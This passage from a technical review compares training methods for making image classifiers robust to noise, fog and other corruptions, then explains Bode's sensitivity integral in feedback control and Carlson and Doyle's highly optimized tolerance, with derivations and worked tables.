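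Training on stylised images combined with noise from a small generator network gave the best average accuracy. Rusak and colleagues trained the generator to produce the noise that most reduced the classifier's accuracy. To the nearest percent, the resulting classifier was at least as accurate as the naturally trained one on every corruption, with 62% on Gaussian noise, 55% on fog and 49% on contrast. Its accuracy on clean images was two points lower, at 74.1%.

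These results come from the compressed ImageNet-C files, which hid a six-point loss on fog in Ford and colleagues' comparison. The gains on fog here are nine and eleven points, so compression probably accounts for only part of them.

### One network for each end of the spectrum

In their RoHL method, Saikia and colleagues trained one network to be robust to high-frequency corruptions and another to be robust to low-frequency ones, then averaged the two networks' output probabilities.

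To build the high-frequency specialist, they penalised rapid variation in the network's first layer. Each filter in that layer produces a feature map, a grid of responses $F[i,j]$ to different parts of the image. The total variation of a map is the sum of the differences between neighbouring responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TV}(F)=\sum_{i,j}\big|F[i,j+1]-F[i,j]\big|+\big|F[i+1,j]-F[i,j]\big|.$$

A row of responses 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has a total variation of 4, while 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, the same as a gradual rise from 0 to 1. The penalty therefore discourages rapidly alternating responses but does not favour a gentle slope over a sharp edge, whereas a low-pass filter would blur the edge as well. Saikia and colleagues add up the total variation of all the first-layer maps, multiply it by $10^{-5}$ and add it to the classification loss. Penalising deeper layers was less effective.

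They then trained the high-frequency specialist further on images with Gaussian noise and blur. The low-frequency specialist had further training on images with altered contrast. Both started from AugMix. The table gives error rates in percent for an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet-100, with the error on corrupted images as a plain average over the 15 corruptions:

| Networks | Clean images | Corrupted images |
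|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 11.8 | 40.9 |
| AugMix with the total-variation penalty | 14.8 | 35.9 |
| AugMix, then noise and blur | 13.2 | 32.5 |
| AugMix with the penalty, then noise and blur | 16.0 | 31.5 |
| AugMix, then contrast | 11.8 | 39.1 |
| Pair: both AugMix | 10.9 | 39.1 |
| Pair: both AugMix, then noise, blur and contrast | 11.0 | 29.0 |
| Pair: specialists without the penalty | 11.4 | 28.4 |
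| Pair: specialists with the penalty | 11.7 | 25.9 |

The total-variation penalty reduced errors on every high-frequency corruption, including noise the network was not trained on, but increased them on clean images and on brightness, contrast and fog. The effect on clean images depends on the architecture. A DenseNet's clean error rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. MNasNet, a small network designed for phones, had a slightly lower clean error with the penalty, 11.6% instead of 11.8%, and its error on corrupted images fell from 45.2% to 39.0%.

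Training on images with altered contrast improved accuracy on fog, frost and brightness without raising the clean error. It also improved accuracy on some noise but reduced it on blur. The improvement on fog supports the view that Yin's fog-like noise failed because it matched fog's spectrum without reducing the image's contrast.

Specialisation alone lowered the pair's average error on corrupted images by only 0.6 points, from 29.0% for two identical all-round networks, each trained with noise, blur and contrast, to 28.4% for two specialists without the penalty. Most of the improvement over a pair of plain AugMix networks therefore came from the extra training images. Adding the penalty lowered the error by another 2.5 points. The final pair had about the same clean error as one AugMix network but needs twice the computation, and its clean error was 0.8 points higher than that of an ordinary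 pair.

On full ImageNet, Saikia and colleagues started from networks trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment. DeepAugment distorts photographs by passing them through image-processing networks with randomly altered weights. The specialist pair had lower errors than a standard ResNet-50 on clean images (22.7% against 23.9%) and on all 15 corruptions. Compared with an ordinary pair trained with the same two methods, it had lower errors on 11 corruptions, equal errors on fog and snow, and higher errors on motion and zoom blur.

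The improvement also carried over to real fog. The specialist pair misclassified 17.7% of objects cropped from traffic photographs taken in fog, compared with 26.3% for a network with standard training and 19.0% for the ordinary pair. It also made slightly fewer errors than either of them in clear weather. But when the task included locating objects as well as classifying them, the specialist pair did slightly worse in fog than the ordinary pair.

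### Resemblance between training and test images

These methods may do well partly because their training images resemble the test corruptions. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) give motion blur as an example. Overlaid shifted copies of a picture look like motion blur, and networks trained on them were much better at recognising motion-blurred images. AugMix also blends shifted copies, and its largest gain in Rusak and colleagues' results was on motion blur, where accuracy rose from 39% to 54%.

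Removing the obvious overlaps does not prevent this. AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment and leaves out the ones named contrast and brightness, but Saikia and colleagues' list still includes autocontrast and equalisation, which also change an image's contrast.

To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues describe each transformation $t$ by the average change it makes to the last hidden layer $\hat f$ of an ordinary network:

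$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

The distance between a training method and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average $f$ to the closest of 100,000 transformations drawn from the method. The measure uses the closest transformation because networks learn well from rare examples. When networks were trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, their error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

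They then trained CIFAR-10 networks with each of the 512 subsets of nine basic operations. The distance predicted the error well for 12 of the 15 corruptions, with a rank correlation above 0.6. It did poorly on brightness and did not predict AutoAugment's error in fog, so this resemblance does not explain AutoAugment's success on fog.

For a direct test, they designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with default training would find the old and new sets about equally hard. The error rates of ResNet-50 networks, in percent, were:

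| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Every augmentation method tested did worse on the new corruptions than on those in ImageNet-C, but by very different amounts. AugMix reduced the error by 8.9 points on ImageNet-C and 5.3 on the new corruptions, so more than half of its benefit carried over. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to one square of each image, reduced it by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.1 on the new corruptions. The results still depend heavily on the choice of corruptions. Without the two on which it helped most, AutoAugment had an error of 57.3%, almost the same as the 57.4% for default training.

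Noise training again made models less robust to low-frequency corruption in this test. Error on brownish noise, a new corruption with most of its energy at low frequencies, rose from 37.5% with default training to 38.9% with Patch Gaussian and 41.0% with Rusak and colleagues' learned noise. AugMix also raised it, to 38.8%, but AutoAugment lowered it to 34.5%. This is good evidence that AutoAugment's robustness at low frequencies extends beyond the standard benchmark.

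Mintun and colleagues also found that adding a few operations similar to a corruption reduces error on it much more than adding many dissimilar ones increases that error. Broad training can therefore cover more kinds of corruption with little added error on those it already covers, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between them.

More recent results on the same new corruptions are mixed. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report errors divided by AlexNet's for a ResNet-50 trained with several common augmentations. AugMix lowered this normalised error by 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and by 4.6 on the new corruptions, so its whole benefit carried over. AutoAugment's benefit shrank from 3.5 points to 2.5. They used PyTorch's standard version of AugMix, which alters the images but omits the consistency penalty. That is probably one reason AugMix's benefit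 on ImageNet-C is so much smaller than in Mintun's test.

### Newer training recipes and larger models

Yang and colleagues' own method changes the filters in a network's first layers early in training. It keeps the half whose responses change least when the image is corrupted, and replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or reshuffled copies of those. The table compares it with other ways of improving a network, using results from Saikia and colleagues for the first two rows and from Yang and colleagues for the others. All the figures are errors as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better:

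| Network | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast | Pixelation | Average of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 80 | 66 | 71 | 77 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 61 | 61 | 53 | 54 | 65.8 |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe | 68 | 49 | 46 | 81 | 66.5 |
| ResNet-50, newer recipe and filter selection | 57 | 53 | 46 | 55 | 61.5 |
| ConvNeXt-base, newer recipe | 50 | 51 | 39 | 59 | 53.6 |
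| ConvNeXt-base, newer recipe and filter selection | 45 | 44 | 37 | 60 | 50.7 |

More training data improved accuracy on every corruption, but unevenly. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection of photographs, reduced the normalised error by 19 points on Gaussian noise and 18 on contrast, but by only 5 on fog. The newer training recipe, which combines longer training with varied augmentation and blended images, helped most on contrast and fog but made performance on pixelated images slightly worse.

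ConvNeXt-base, a more modern network with more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, also does better on 14 of the 15 corruptions under the newer recipe, but its error in fog is two points higher. The two networks differ in design as well as size, so size may not be the reason for these differences. Fog is the only corruption on which neither extra data nor a bigger network has helped much.

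Whether fog lags behind noise depends on the model and on whether one compares accuracy or improvement. When errors reported relative to AlexNet's are converted back to accuracy, ConvNeXt-base classifies about 56% of images correctly under Gaussian noise, 58% in fog and 66% at altered contrast. Fog is therefore no harder than noise for this network, but accuracy in fog has improved the least over the standard ResNet-50, by about 12 points, compared with 27 each for noise and contrast. For Saikia's specialist pair, which trained on noise, fog is clearly harder, at about 57% against 68% for Gaussian noise. Contrast no longer lags in either case.

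The filter-selection method shows that the old trade-off still occurs. On ResNet-50, it reduced normalised error by about 11 points on each kind of noise but increased it on fog, snow and brightness. Accuracy fell by about three percentage points on fog, but by only 1.2 on clean images. On ConvNeXt-base, the method improved performance on noise, fog and contrast, and worsened it only on elastic distortion and pixelation. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points. On MobileNetV2, a much smaller network, accuracy improved on all 15 corruptions and on clean images, so avoiding the trade-off doesn't require a larger network.

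Some of the benefit probably comes from overlap with the benchmark, because Yang and colleagues choose the filters by testing them on images with altered contrast and added noise, both of which are in ImageNet-C. When they applied the method to a network trained with AugMix, its normalised error fell from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but rose from 74.8 to 75.4 on Mintun's new corruptions.

In the same study, the total-variation penalty alone raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C by only 0.6 points. Saikia's larger gains came from combining the penalty with AugMix and, for the specialist, also with noise and blur.

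Another recent method, supervised contrastive learning, trains a network to represent images from the same category in similar ways. Ranabhat and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 70.8% to 71.4% on fog and from 53.8% to 54.6% on contrast, but lowered it from 45.1% to 42.6% on Gaussian noise. Accuracy on clean images rose by 1.4 points, more than on fog or contrast, so the method probably gives no specific protection against those two corruptions.

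### Models trained on images and text

For models trained on very large collections of images and text, noise seems to be a bigger problem than fog. *SwordBench* (2026) applied all 19 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions to CLIP's input images, and only Gaussian and shot noise consistently lowered accuracy across versions of the model. The drop became visible at the third of five severity levels for Gaussian noise and the fourth for shot noise. Naturally trained ImageNet networks also handle fog better than noise.

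*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that models that answer questions about images are fairly robust to many common corruptions, and suggests that their training data already contain many images with such corruptions. Its tests covered noise, blur and snow, but not fog or lowered contrast. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 84 CLIP models in which the architecture of the image encoder also strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

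Average accuracy can also hide losses in these models. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers 13 models and 19 corruptions and reports that accuracy can rise under a corruption while the models become less reliable on questions they had answered correctly before.

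## Bode's sensitivity integral: a proved conservation law

In a feedback loop, under fairly general conditions, no redesign of the controller can reduce disturbances at every frequency. Hendrik Bode published the theorem behind this limit in 1945. Csete and Doyle (2002), in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, call it the "conservation of fragility" law and consider it the most rigorously established trade-off in complex systems. In image classification, by contrast, some training methods improve accuracy on both noisy and foggy images.

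### Feedback loops and the sensitivity function

A thermostat controls a room's temperature through a feedback loop. The temperature is the loop's output, and a disturbance is an outside influence on it, such as cold air from a window. When the thermometer reads low, the controller corrects the temperature by adding heat. This correction arrives late because the thermometer takes time to register a change and the heater takes time to warm the room.

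A heating correction that comes ten minutes late is still about right when the weather cools over a whole day. But if cold gusts come every twenty minutes, the extra heat arrives just as the gust ends, and the temperature swings more than it would with no controller.

In this theory, frequency means frequency in time. Control engineers usually measure it in radians per unit of time, written $\omega$, where one cycle is $2\pi$ radians.

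Suppose a disturbance $d$ varies as a sine wave of one frequency. The loop gain $L$ is the factor by which a signal changes in one trip around the loop. It is a complex number, with a magnitude for the change in size and an angle for the shift in timing. The loop subtracts the returning signal from the disturbance, so the output $y$ satisfies $y=d-Ly$, and therefore

$$y=Sd,\qquad S=\frac{1}{1+L}.$$

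$S$ is the sensitivity function. Feedback shrinks the disturbance to a tenth of its size where $|S|=0.1$, leaves its size unchanged where $|S|=1$, and triples it where $|S|=3$.

A loop gain of 9 gives $S=0.1$. A loop gain of $-0.7$ gives $S=1/0.3\approx3.3$. The minus sign means the signal returns half a cycle late, so the correction pushes in the same direction as the disturbance. As $L$ approaches $-1$, $S$ grows without limit.

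The same function describes how well a loop tolerates faults in its own parts. If the gain of the controlled system drifts by 1%, the gain of the whole loop drifts by about $|S|$ times 1%.

### The theorem and its conditions

Fragility at a given frequency is $\ln|S|$, which is negative where the loop suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. Bode's theorem, in its simplest form, is

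$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\mathrm{i}\omega)|\,d\omega=0.$$

On a plot of $\ln|S|$ with a linear frequency axis, the area below zero equals the area above it. On the logarithmic axis that engineers often use, the two areas generally look unequal.

The conditions concern the poles and zeros of $L$. Engineers write $L$ as a function of a complex variable $s$, and setting $s=\mathrm{i}\omega$ gives the response to a sine wave. In the theorem, $L$ is a ratio of two polynomials. A zero is a value of $s$ at which $L$ is zero, and a pole is a value at which $L$ is infinite.

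Poles describe how a system moves when left alone. A pole at $-2$ corresponds to a motion that dies away as $e^{-2t}$, a pole at $+2$ corresponds to one that grows as $e^{2t}$, and a pair of complex poles corresponds to an oscillation. The poles of $L$ are the open-loop poles, which describe the system with the feedback disconnected. Connecting the feedback moves the poles to new positions, called the closed-loop poles. A loop is stable if all its closed-loop poles have negative real parts.

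The integral is zero if the closed loop is stable, no open-loop pole has a positive real part, and $L$ has at least two more poles than zeros (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019, *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*). The last condition makes $L$ decrease at least as fast as $1/\omega^2$ at high frequencies, so the loop barely responds to very fast disturbances.

### Why the areas cancel

Emami-Naeini and de Roover give a derivation that needs little more than algebra. Write $L=N/D$, where $N$ and $D$ are polynomials in $s$. Then

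$$S=\frac{1}{1+N/D}=\frac{D}{D+N}.$$

The roots of $D$ are the open-loop poles $p_i$, and the roots of $D+N$ are the closed-loop poles $q_i$. So $|S|$ is a product of terms of the form $|\mathrm{i}\omega-p_i|/|\mathrm{i}\omega-q_i|$, and $\ln|S|$ is a sum of their logarithms. For a stable open-loop pole at $-a$ and a closed-loop pole at $-b$, one such term contributes

$$\int_0^\infty \ln\frac{|\mathrm{i}\omega+a|}{|\mathrm{i}\omega+b|}\,d\omega=\frac{\pi}{2}(a-b).$$

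Adding up the terms gives

$$\int_0^\infty\ln|S(\mathrm{i}\omega)|\,d\omega=\frac{\pi}{2}\Big(\sum_i q_i-\sum_i p_i\Big).$$

The total therefore depends only on how far feedback moves the sum of the poles. Complex poles come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel.

The sum of a polynomial's roots depends only on its two highest coefficients. For example, $s^2+5s+6$ has roots $-2$ and $-3$, which sum to $-5$, and changing the 6 changes the roots but not their sum. If $L$ has at least two more poles than zeros, the degree of $N$ is at least two lower than that of $D$, so adding $N$ to $D$ changes neither coefficient. Feedback can therefore make one motion die away faster only if others die away more slowly, and the integral stays at zero.

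### Csete and Doyle's integral-feedback model

Csete and Doyle illustrate the law with a small model of integral feedback, a method common in engineering and probably in cells. With primes for rates of change, it is

$$x'=-k_1y-k_2x,\qquad a'=g(r+x),\qquad y=d+a.$$

The reference signal $r$ sets the desired output, $x$ is the controller's signal, $a$ is the correction and $g$ is the gain, or strength, of the response. The correction keeps changing until $r+x$ is zero. If $r$ and $d$ are constant, $y$ settles at $(k_2/k_1)\,r$ whatever the size of the disturbance or the gain, so the loop cancels a constant disturbance completely, even if its parts are imprecise.

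For disturbances that vary, the equations give

$$L=\frac{gk_1}{s(s+k_2)},\qquad S=\frac{s(s+k_2)}{s^2+k_2s+gk_1}.$$

The open-loop poles are 0 and $-k_2$, and the closed-loop poles also add up to $-k_2$. The integral is therefore zero for every positive $g$. The pole at 0 lies on the border between stable and unstable and adds nothing to the integral.

With Csete and Doyle's values $k_1=0.01$ and $k_2=0.1$, the formula gives the results below. The natural frequency, $\sqrt{gk_1}$, is the frequency at which the loop would oscillate without damping. The last column gives the area between the curve and zero over the frequencies the loop suppresses.

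| Gain $g$ | Size of $S$ at frequency 0.01 | Natural frequency | Size of $S$ at the natural frequency | Area of suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.032 | 1.05 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.41 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 3.3 | 0.43 |

Raising the gain from 0.1 to 10 reduces what remains of a slow disturbance from 75% of its original size to 1%. But the stronger loop more than triples disturbances near a frequency of 0.32. At that frequency, $L$ is about $-0.91-0.29\mathrm{i}$, so the signal returns at almost full strength and nearly half a cycle late. After a sudden disturbance, the output recovers faster with the stronger loop but oscillates on the way.

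The loop suppresses disturbances below the natural frequency divided by $\sqrt2$ and amplifies those above it. The natural frequency rises with the gain, so this boundary does too. A disturbance at frequency 0.1 grows by 5% in the weakest loop and shrinks by 84% in the strongest. More gain therefore reduces some moderately fast disturbances as well as slow ones.

The areas of suppression and amplification are both about 35 times larger in the strongest loop than in the weakest. The law fixes only the difference between the two areas, so it does not limit how robust a loop can be at the frequencies that matter most to its designer, if the designer can accept enough amplification elsewhere. Csete and Doyle advise putting the amplification where it is tolerable and where uncertainty is relatively small.

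A controller can completely cancel a disturbance of one known frequency if it contains a model of what produces that disturbance. The integral still applies to the whole loop.

### Conditions that change the total

Ariaei, Jonckheere and Chang (2022), in *Bode Integral Limitation For Irrational Systems*, give a version of the theorem that covers two exceptions. For a stable closed loop, and counting frequencies from zero upward, it becomes

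$$\int_0^\infty\ln|S(\mathrm{i}\omega)|\,d\omega=\pi\sum_k\mathrm{Re}(p_k)-\frac{\pi}{2}\lim_{s\to\infty}sL(s),$$

where the sum covers only the unstable open-loop poles.

The first term arises when the system being controlled is unstable, like a rocket balanced on its exhaust. A pole at $+p$ has the same effect on $|S|$ as one at $-p$, because $\mathrm{i}\omega$ is equally far from both. The unstable pole therefore counts as $-p$ in the calculation above, which lowers the sum of the open-loop poles by $2p$ and raises the integral by $\pi p$. Amplification then has to outweigh suppression by an amount that grows with the speed of the instability.

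The second term is zero if $L$ has at least two more poles than zeros. If it has only one more, the total can be negative, in which case the loop suppresses more than it amplifies. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give the example $L=(s+1)/s^2$. Its open-loop poles are both at 0, its closed-loop poles add up to $-1$, and the integral is $-\pi/2$.

An even simpler loop has no trade-off. If the controller in Csete and Doyle's model passed on its measurement without lag, the loop gain would be $c/s$, with $c$ a positive constant. Then $S=s/(s+c)$, whose magnitude is below 1 at every frequency, so the total is below zero. Csete and Doyle therefore overstate the law when they say that it holds for arbitrary control systems, with rare exceptions in which the total is above zero.

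How much this matters in practice depends on the equipment. Chen's lecture slides, *Principles of Feedback Design*, point out that the response of mechanical systems usually fades at least as fast as $1/s$. A motor's response from force to velocity fades at about that rate. Turning force into position takes a second integration, which adds another pole. Sensors and actuators also add lags, so a model of a real loop with only one more pole than zeros probably leaves some poles out.

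Some systems first respond in the wrong direction. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* gives the example of a car steered by its rear wheels, which starts a turn by moving slightly the opposite way. Such a system has a zero with a positive real part, and its loop obeys a second integral constraint that gives little weight to high frequencies. The designer therefore cannot avoid the trade-off by moving the amplification to ever higher frequencies.

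Steering with the front wheels removes the problem. The total is therefore fixed for a given controlled system, but redesigning that system can change it. The same article describes a model of stem cells in which feedback adjusts how often a cell renews itself and how often it matures. Allowing the cells a third fate, such as dying or becoming another cell type, made the model much better at rejecting disturbances.

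### Stein's "dirt" and the limits of bandwidth

Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, compares the integral to the conservation laws for mass and energy. He proposed calling the conserved quantity "dirt" because it had no name, and Emami-Naeini and de Roover quote him as calling the law "conservation of sensitivity dirt". A control designer is like someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it. Reducing sensitivity at low frequencies increases it at other frequencies.

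In theory, the amplification can be very small at every frequency, because it can be spread over an unlimited range. If a loop reduces disturbances tenfold at all frequencies from 0 to 1, the area of suppression is $\ln 10\approx2.3$. Amplification spread evenly over the next unit of frequency must also be tenfold to balance that area. Spread over the next ten units, it is 26%, and over the next thousand, only 0.2%.

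Stein objects that a thin layer needs precise control over the whole range. The size and timing of $L$ must follow an exact curve, and no physical system behaves that predictably at very high frequencies. Beams vibrate, motors reach their power limits and computers take samples at a limited rate. A designer can rely on the loop's behaviour only up to a certain frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, $\Omega_a$. Nearly all the suppression and amplification has to take place below it.

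Balancing a stick on the hand shows the effect. If all the weight is at the top, the stick has an unstable pole at $p=\sqrt{9.8/\ell}$ per second, where $\ell$ is its length in metres. Stein takes the available bandwidth of a person to be about two cycles per second, or 12.6 radians per second. With the amplification spread evenly over that range, the integral gives

$$|S|=e^{\pi p/\Omega_a}.$$

This is about 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 3.0 for half a metre and 12 for ten centimetres. Shorter sticks fall faster, which is why people can balance a broom but not a pencil.

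Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, show that delay imposes a similar limit. They study $T=1-S$, which measures how strongly the system responds to errors in what the person balancing the stick sees. With a delay of $\tau$ seconds, any controller must amplify such errors by at least $e^{\tau p}$ at some frequency. For a typical delay of 0.3 seconds and a stick much lighter than the person, this minimum is about 2.6 for a one-metre stick and 20 for a ten-centimetre stick. The minimum is higher if the person looks at a low point on the stick, because its movement there is harder to see.

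Stein also applied the integral to the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that was unstable in pitch. Several design teams had failed to meet a military standard for how much extra lag the control loop could tolerate. The aircraft had an unstable pole at 6 radians per second, needed good control up to 3 radians per second, and had an available bandwidth of 40 radians per second. From these figures, Stein estimated that $|S|$ would peak at about 1.7, whereas a peak below about 1.3 would have guaranteed the required tolerance. The teams could have used this short calculation to see in advance that the standard would be hard to meet.

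Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecked this analysis with detailed models of the X-29. He confirmed Stein's general conclusions but found that Stein had misidentified the source of the bandwidth limit. Stein attributed the limit to airframe bending at about 40 radians per second, while according to NASA's documents the first bending vibration occurs at about 70. Although the theorem is exact, any estimate of the peak depends on where one judges the available bandwidth to end.

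Digital controllers have a fixed upper limit on frequency, since a signal sampled once per step cannot represent anything faster than half a cycle per step, or $\omega=\pi$. Iglesias and Zang (2002), in *A Nonlinear Version of Bode's Sensitivity Integral*, use this to bound the peak. If a loop with a stable open loop keeps $|S|$ below $\varepsilon$ at every frequency up to $\Omega$, then the peak must be at least

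$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\Omega/(\pi-\Omega)}.$$

Tenfold suppression requires a peak of at least 2.2 if it covers a quarter of the range, and at least 10 if it covers half.

### Nonlinear controllers and limited information

The proof from poles and zeros works only for linear loops, in which doubling the disturbance doubles the response. Many real controllers are nonlinear, and for them $S$ is not defined as a function of frequency. Iglesias and Zang restate the law using entropy rate, which measures how unpredictable a signal's next value is given all its past values.

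At each step, a discrete-time loop subtracts a correction from the incoming disturbance, using only earlier values to calculate it. Those values determine the correction, so subtracting it shifts the next value without changing its uncertainty given the past. The entropy rate therefore stays the same. In a linear loop, the change in entropy rate equals the average of $\ln|S|$ over frequency, so that average is zero, which is Bode's law.

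For nonlinear loops, Iglesias and Zang prove that the entropy rate does not change if the loop is stable with and without feedback and has fading memory, meaning the influence of the distant past dies out. They conclude that the law comes from causality and does not depend on linearity. The argument does not cover a controller with advance notice of a disturbance, because it could start correcting before the disturbance arrived. Zang and Iglesias's *Nonlinear extension of Bode's integral based on an information-theoretic interpretation* (2003) uses the same entropy approach.

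Martins and Dahleh (2005), in *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback*, allow the system under control to be unstable. They still require it to be linear and unchanging over time, with random disturbances that follow a normal distribution. The controller and the channel that carries its measurements need only be causal, apart from some technical conditions on memory. They define $S$ from the signals themselves, as the square root of the ratio between the power spectra with and without the correction. If the signals have steady statistics and the loop is stable, then

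$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\log_2 S(\omega)\,d\omega\;\ge\;\sum_i\max\{0,\log_2|\lambda_i|\},$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is the factor by which one of the system's own motions grows or shrinks per step. The equals sign has become an inequality because a normal distribution has the highest entropy possible for a given spectrum. A nonlinear controller can produce signals that are not normally distributed, which have less entropy than their spectrum suggests. It can therefore have more net fragility than Bode's formula gives, but never less.

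Their second result limits suppression on its own. Suppose the channel can carry at most $C$ bits per step. The average suppression, measured as $-\log_2 S$ where $S$ is below 1 and as zero elsewhere, cannot exceed

$$C-\sum_i\max\{0,\log_2|\lambda_i|\}.$$

If the system is stable and the loop's channel carries one bit per step, the loop can reduce disturbances fourfold over at most half of the frequency range. If the system has an unstable motion that grows by 41% per step, stabilising it uses half a bit per step, and the limit falls to a quarter of the range. Accepting more amplification at other frequencies does not raise this limit, so a slow channel adds a restriction that is not in Bode's integral.

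When a loop controls several outputs, $S$ is a matrix, and Emami-Naeini and de Roover show that the law applies to the logarithm of its determinant. A loop can then offset better suppression in one output with amplification in another at the same frequency. Martins and Dahleh's later paper, *Feedback Control in the Presence of Noisy Channels* (2008), extends this trade-off to time. Causal feedback cannot reduce the total randomness that disturbances bring into a loop, but it can shift that randomness between moments or between frequencies.

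## Highly optimized tolerance: fragility from a limited budget

Bode's integral concerns feedback loops, but systems without feedback can also be very robust to some hazards and very fragile to others. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed a general explanation in *Highly optimized tolerance* (1999). Engineers and natural selection both tune systems to perform well under the hazards those systems usually meet. Because resources are limited, the tuned systems have little protection against hazards that seemed unlikely, and they can fail badly when one occurs.

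*Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), a shorter paper with the same main title, lists four features of such systems, called HOT systems for short. HOT systems perform well and withstand the hazards they were designed for. They are hypersensitive to design flaws and to unexpected hazards. They have specialized structures that would almost never arise by chance. The sizes of their losses follow a power law, meaning the share of losses larger than $l$ falls roughly as $l^{-\alpha}$ for some constant $\alpha$. Very large losses are much more common under a power law than under a normal distribution.

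Carlson and Doyle showed that design can produce power laws, which physicists had often taken as a sign that a system sits near a critical point, like a material about to change phase, with no design involved. But Carlson and Doyle call power laws the least consequential of the four features. Hypersensitivity is the feature that resembles conserved fragility.

### Firebreaks in the wrong place

Carlson and Doyle's main example is a model forest on a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each of which holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid. If it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to that one through neighbouring cells, and it stops at empty cells. The yield $Y$ is the average share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards:

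$$Y=\rho-\langle f\rangle,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of cells planted and $\langle f\rangle$ is the average share that burns.

If a forester plants trees at random on a very large grid, they form small, separate clusters while they fill less than about 59% of the cells, so a spark burns almost nothing. Beyond that density, one cluster spans the whole grid, and each further tree lowers the yield. Random planting therefore cannot achieve a yield much above 0.59.

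Planting by design gives a much higher yield. Carlson and Doyle started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, each in the cell that gave the highest expected yield for a known pattern of sparks. This produced compact patches separated by firebreaks, with a yield above 0.9. The patches were smaller where sparks were more common.

By Carlson and Doyle's formula, a spark was roughly $10^{20}$ times as likely in one corner of the grid as in the opposite corner, so protecting the far side had practically no benefit.

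When the pattern of sparks changes, the firebreaks are in the wrong place. Carlson and Doyle report that if sparks fall evenly on a forest designed for a bell-shaped pattern, the probability of a fire rises in proportion to its size. Evenly spread sparks hit large patches more often than small ones, and the large patches are no longer where sparks are rare. A random forest does not have this weakness, because its fires have the same distribution of sizes wherever the sparks land. Carlson and Doyle do not give the yield after the change, so the designed forest might still do better than a random one.

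The designed forest is also sensitive to small flaws. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through to the next patch, while one extra tree in a random forest makes little difference on average.

A forest becomes hypersensitive to the pattern of sparks when the forester optimizes its design for an uneven forecast. If the forester instead expects sparks to fall evenly, the best design has patches of equal size, and the average fire is about the same size under any pattern.

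Carlson and Doyle stress that the model is not a realistic account of forestry, but they give water flowing through a pipe as a physical example of the same behaviour. In a straight, smooth pipe, the flow can stay orderly up to a Reynolds number (a measure of speed and pipe width relative to viscosity) of about 100,000. In rough, twisting pipes, it becomes turbulent below 1,000. The smooth pipe carries much more water at the same pressure, but slight roughness or vibration can disrupt its flow.

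### The allocation model

Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, reduce the problem to dividing a budget. Hazard $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$. The designer spends resources $r_i$ on it, and it causes a loss $l(r_i)$, which is smaller when $r_i$ is larger. The aim is to minimize the expected loss,

$$J=\sum_i p_i\,l(r_i),\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i r_i\le R,$$

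where $R$ is the total budget.

At the best allocation, moving a little of the budget from one hazard to another brings no gain. The expected benefit of a little more spending must therefore be the same for every hazard. If $l=1/r$, that benefit is $p_i/r_i^2$, and making it equal across hazards gives

$$r_i=R\,\frac{\sqrt{p_i}}{\sum_j\sqrt{p_j}}.$$

A hazard that is 100 times less likely than another gets a tenth of the resources and causes ten times the loss when it occurs.

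Suppose the budget is 1 and there are two hazards, A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01. The table compares the best allocation with an even split.

| | Best allocation | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for A | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Resources for B | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Loss when A occurs | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Loss when B occurs | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| Expected loss | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Expected loss if the two probabilities swap | 10.9 | 2.0 |

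If the forecast is right, the best allocation has a 40% lower expected loss than the even split, but if the probabilities swap, its expected loss is more than five times the even split's. Smaller errors do much less harm. The even split becomes the better choice only if B's true probability exceeds 9%, nine times the estimate. Doyle and Carlson also warn that wrong probabilities can lead to disastrous allocations, especially for hazards that seemed rare.

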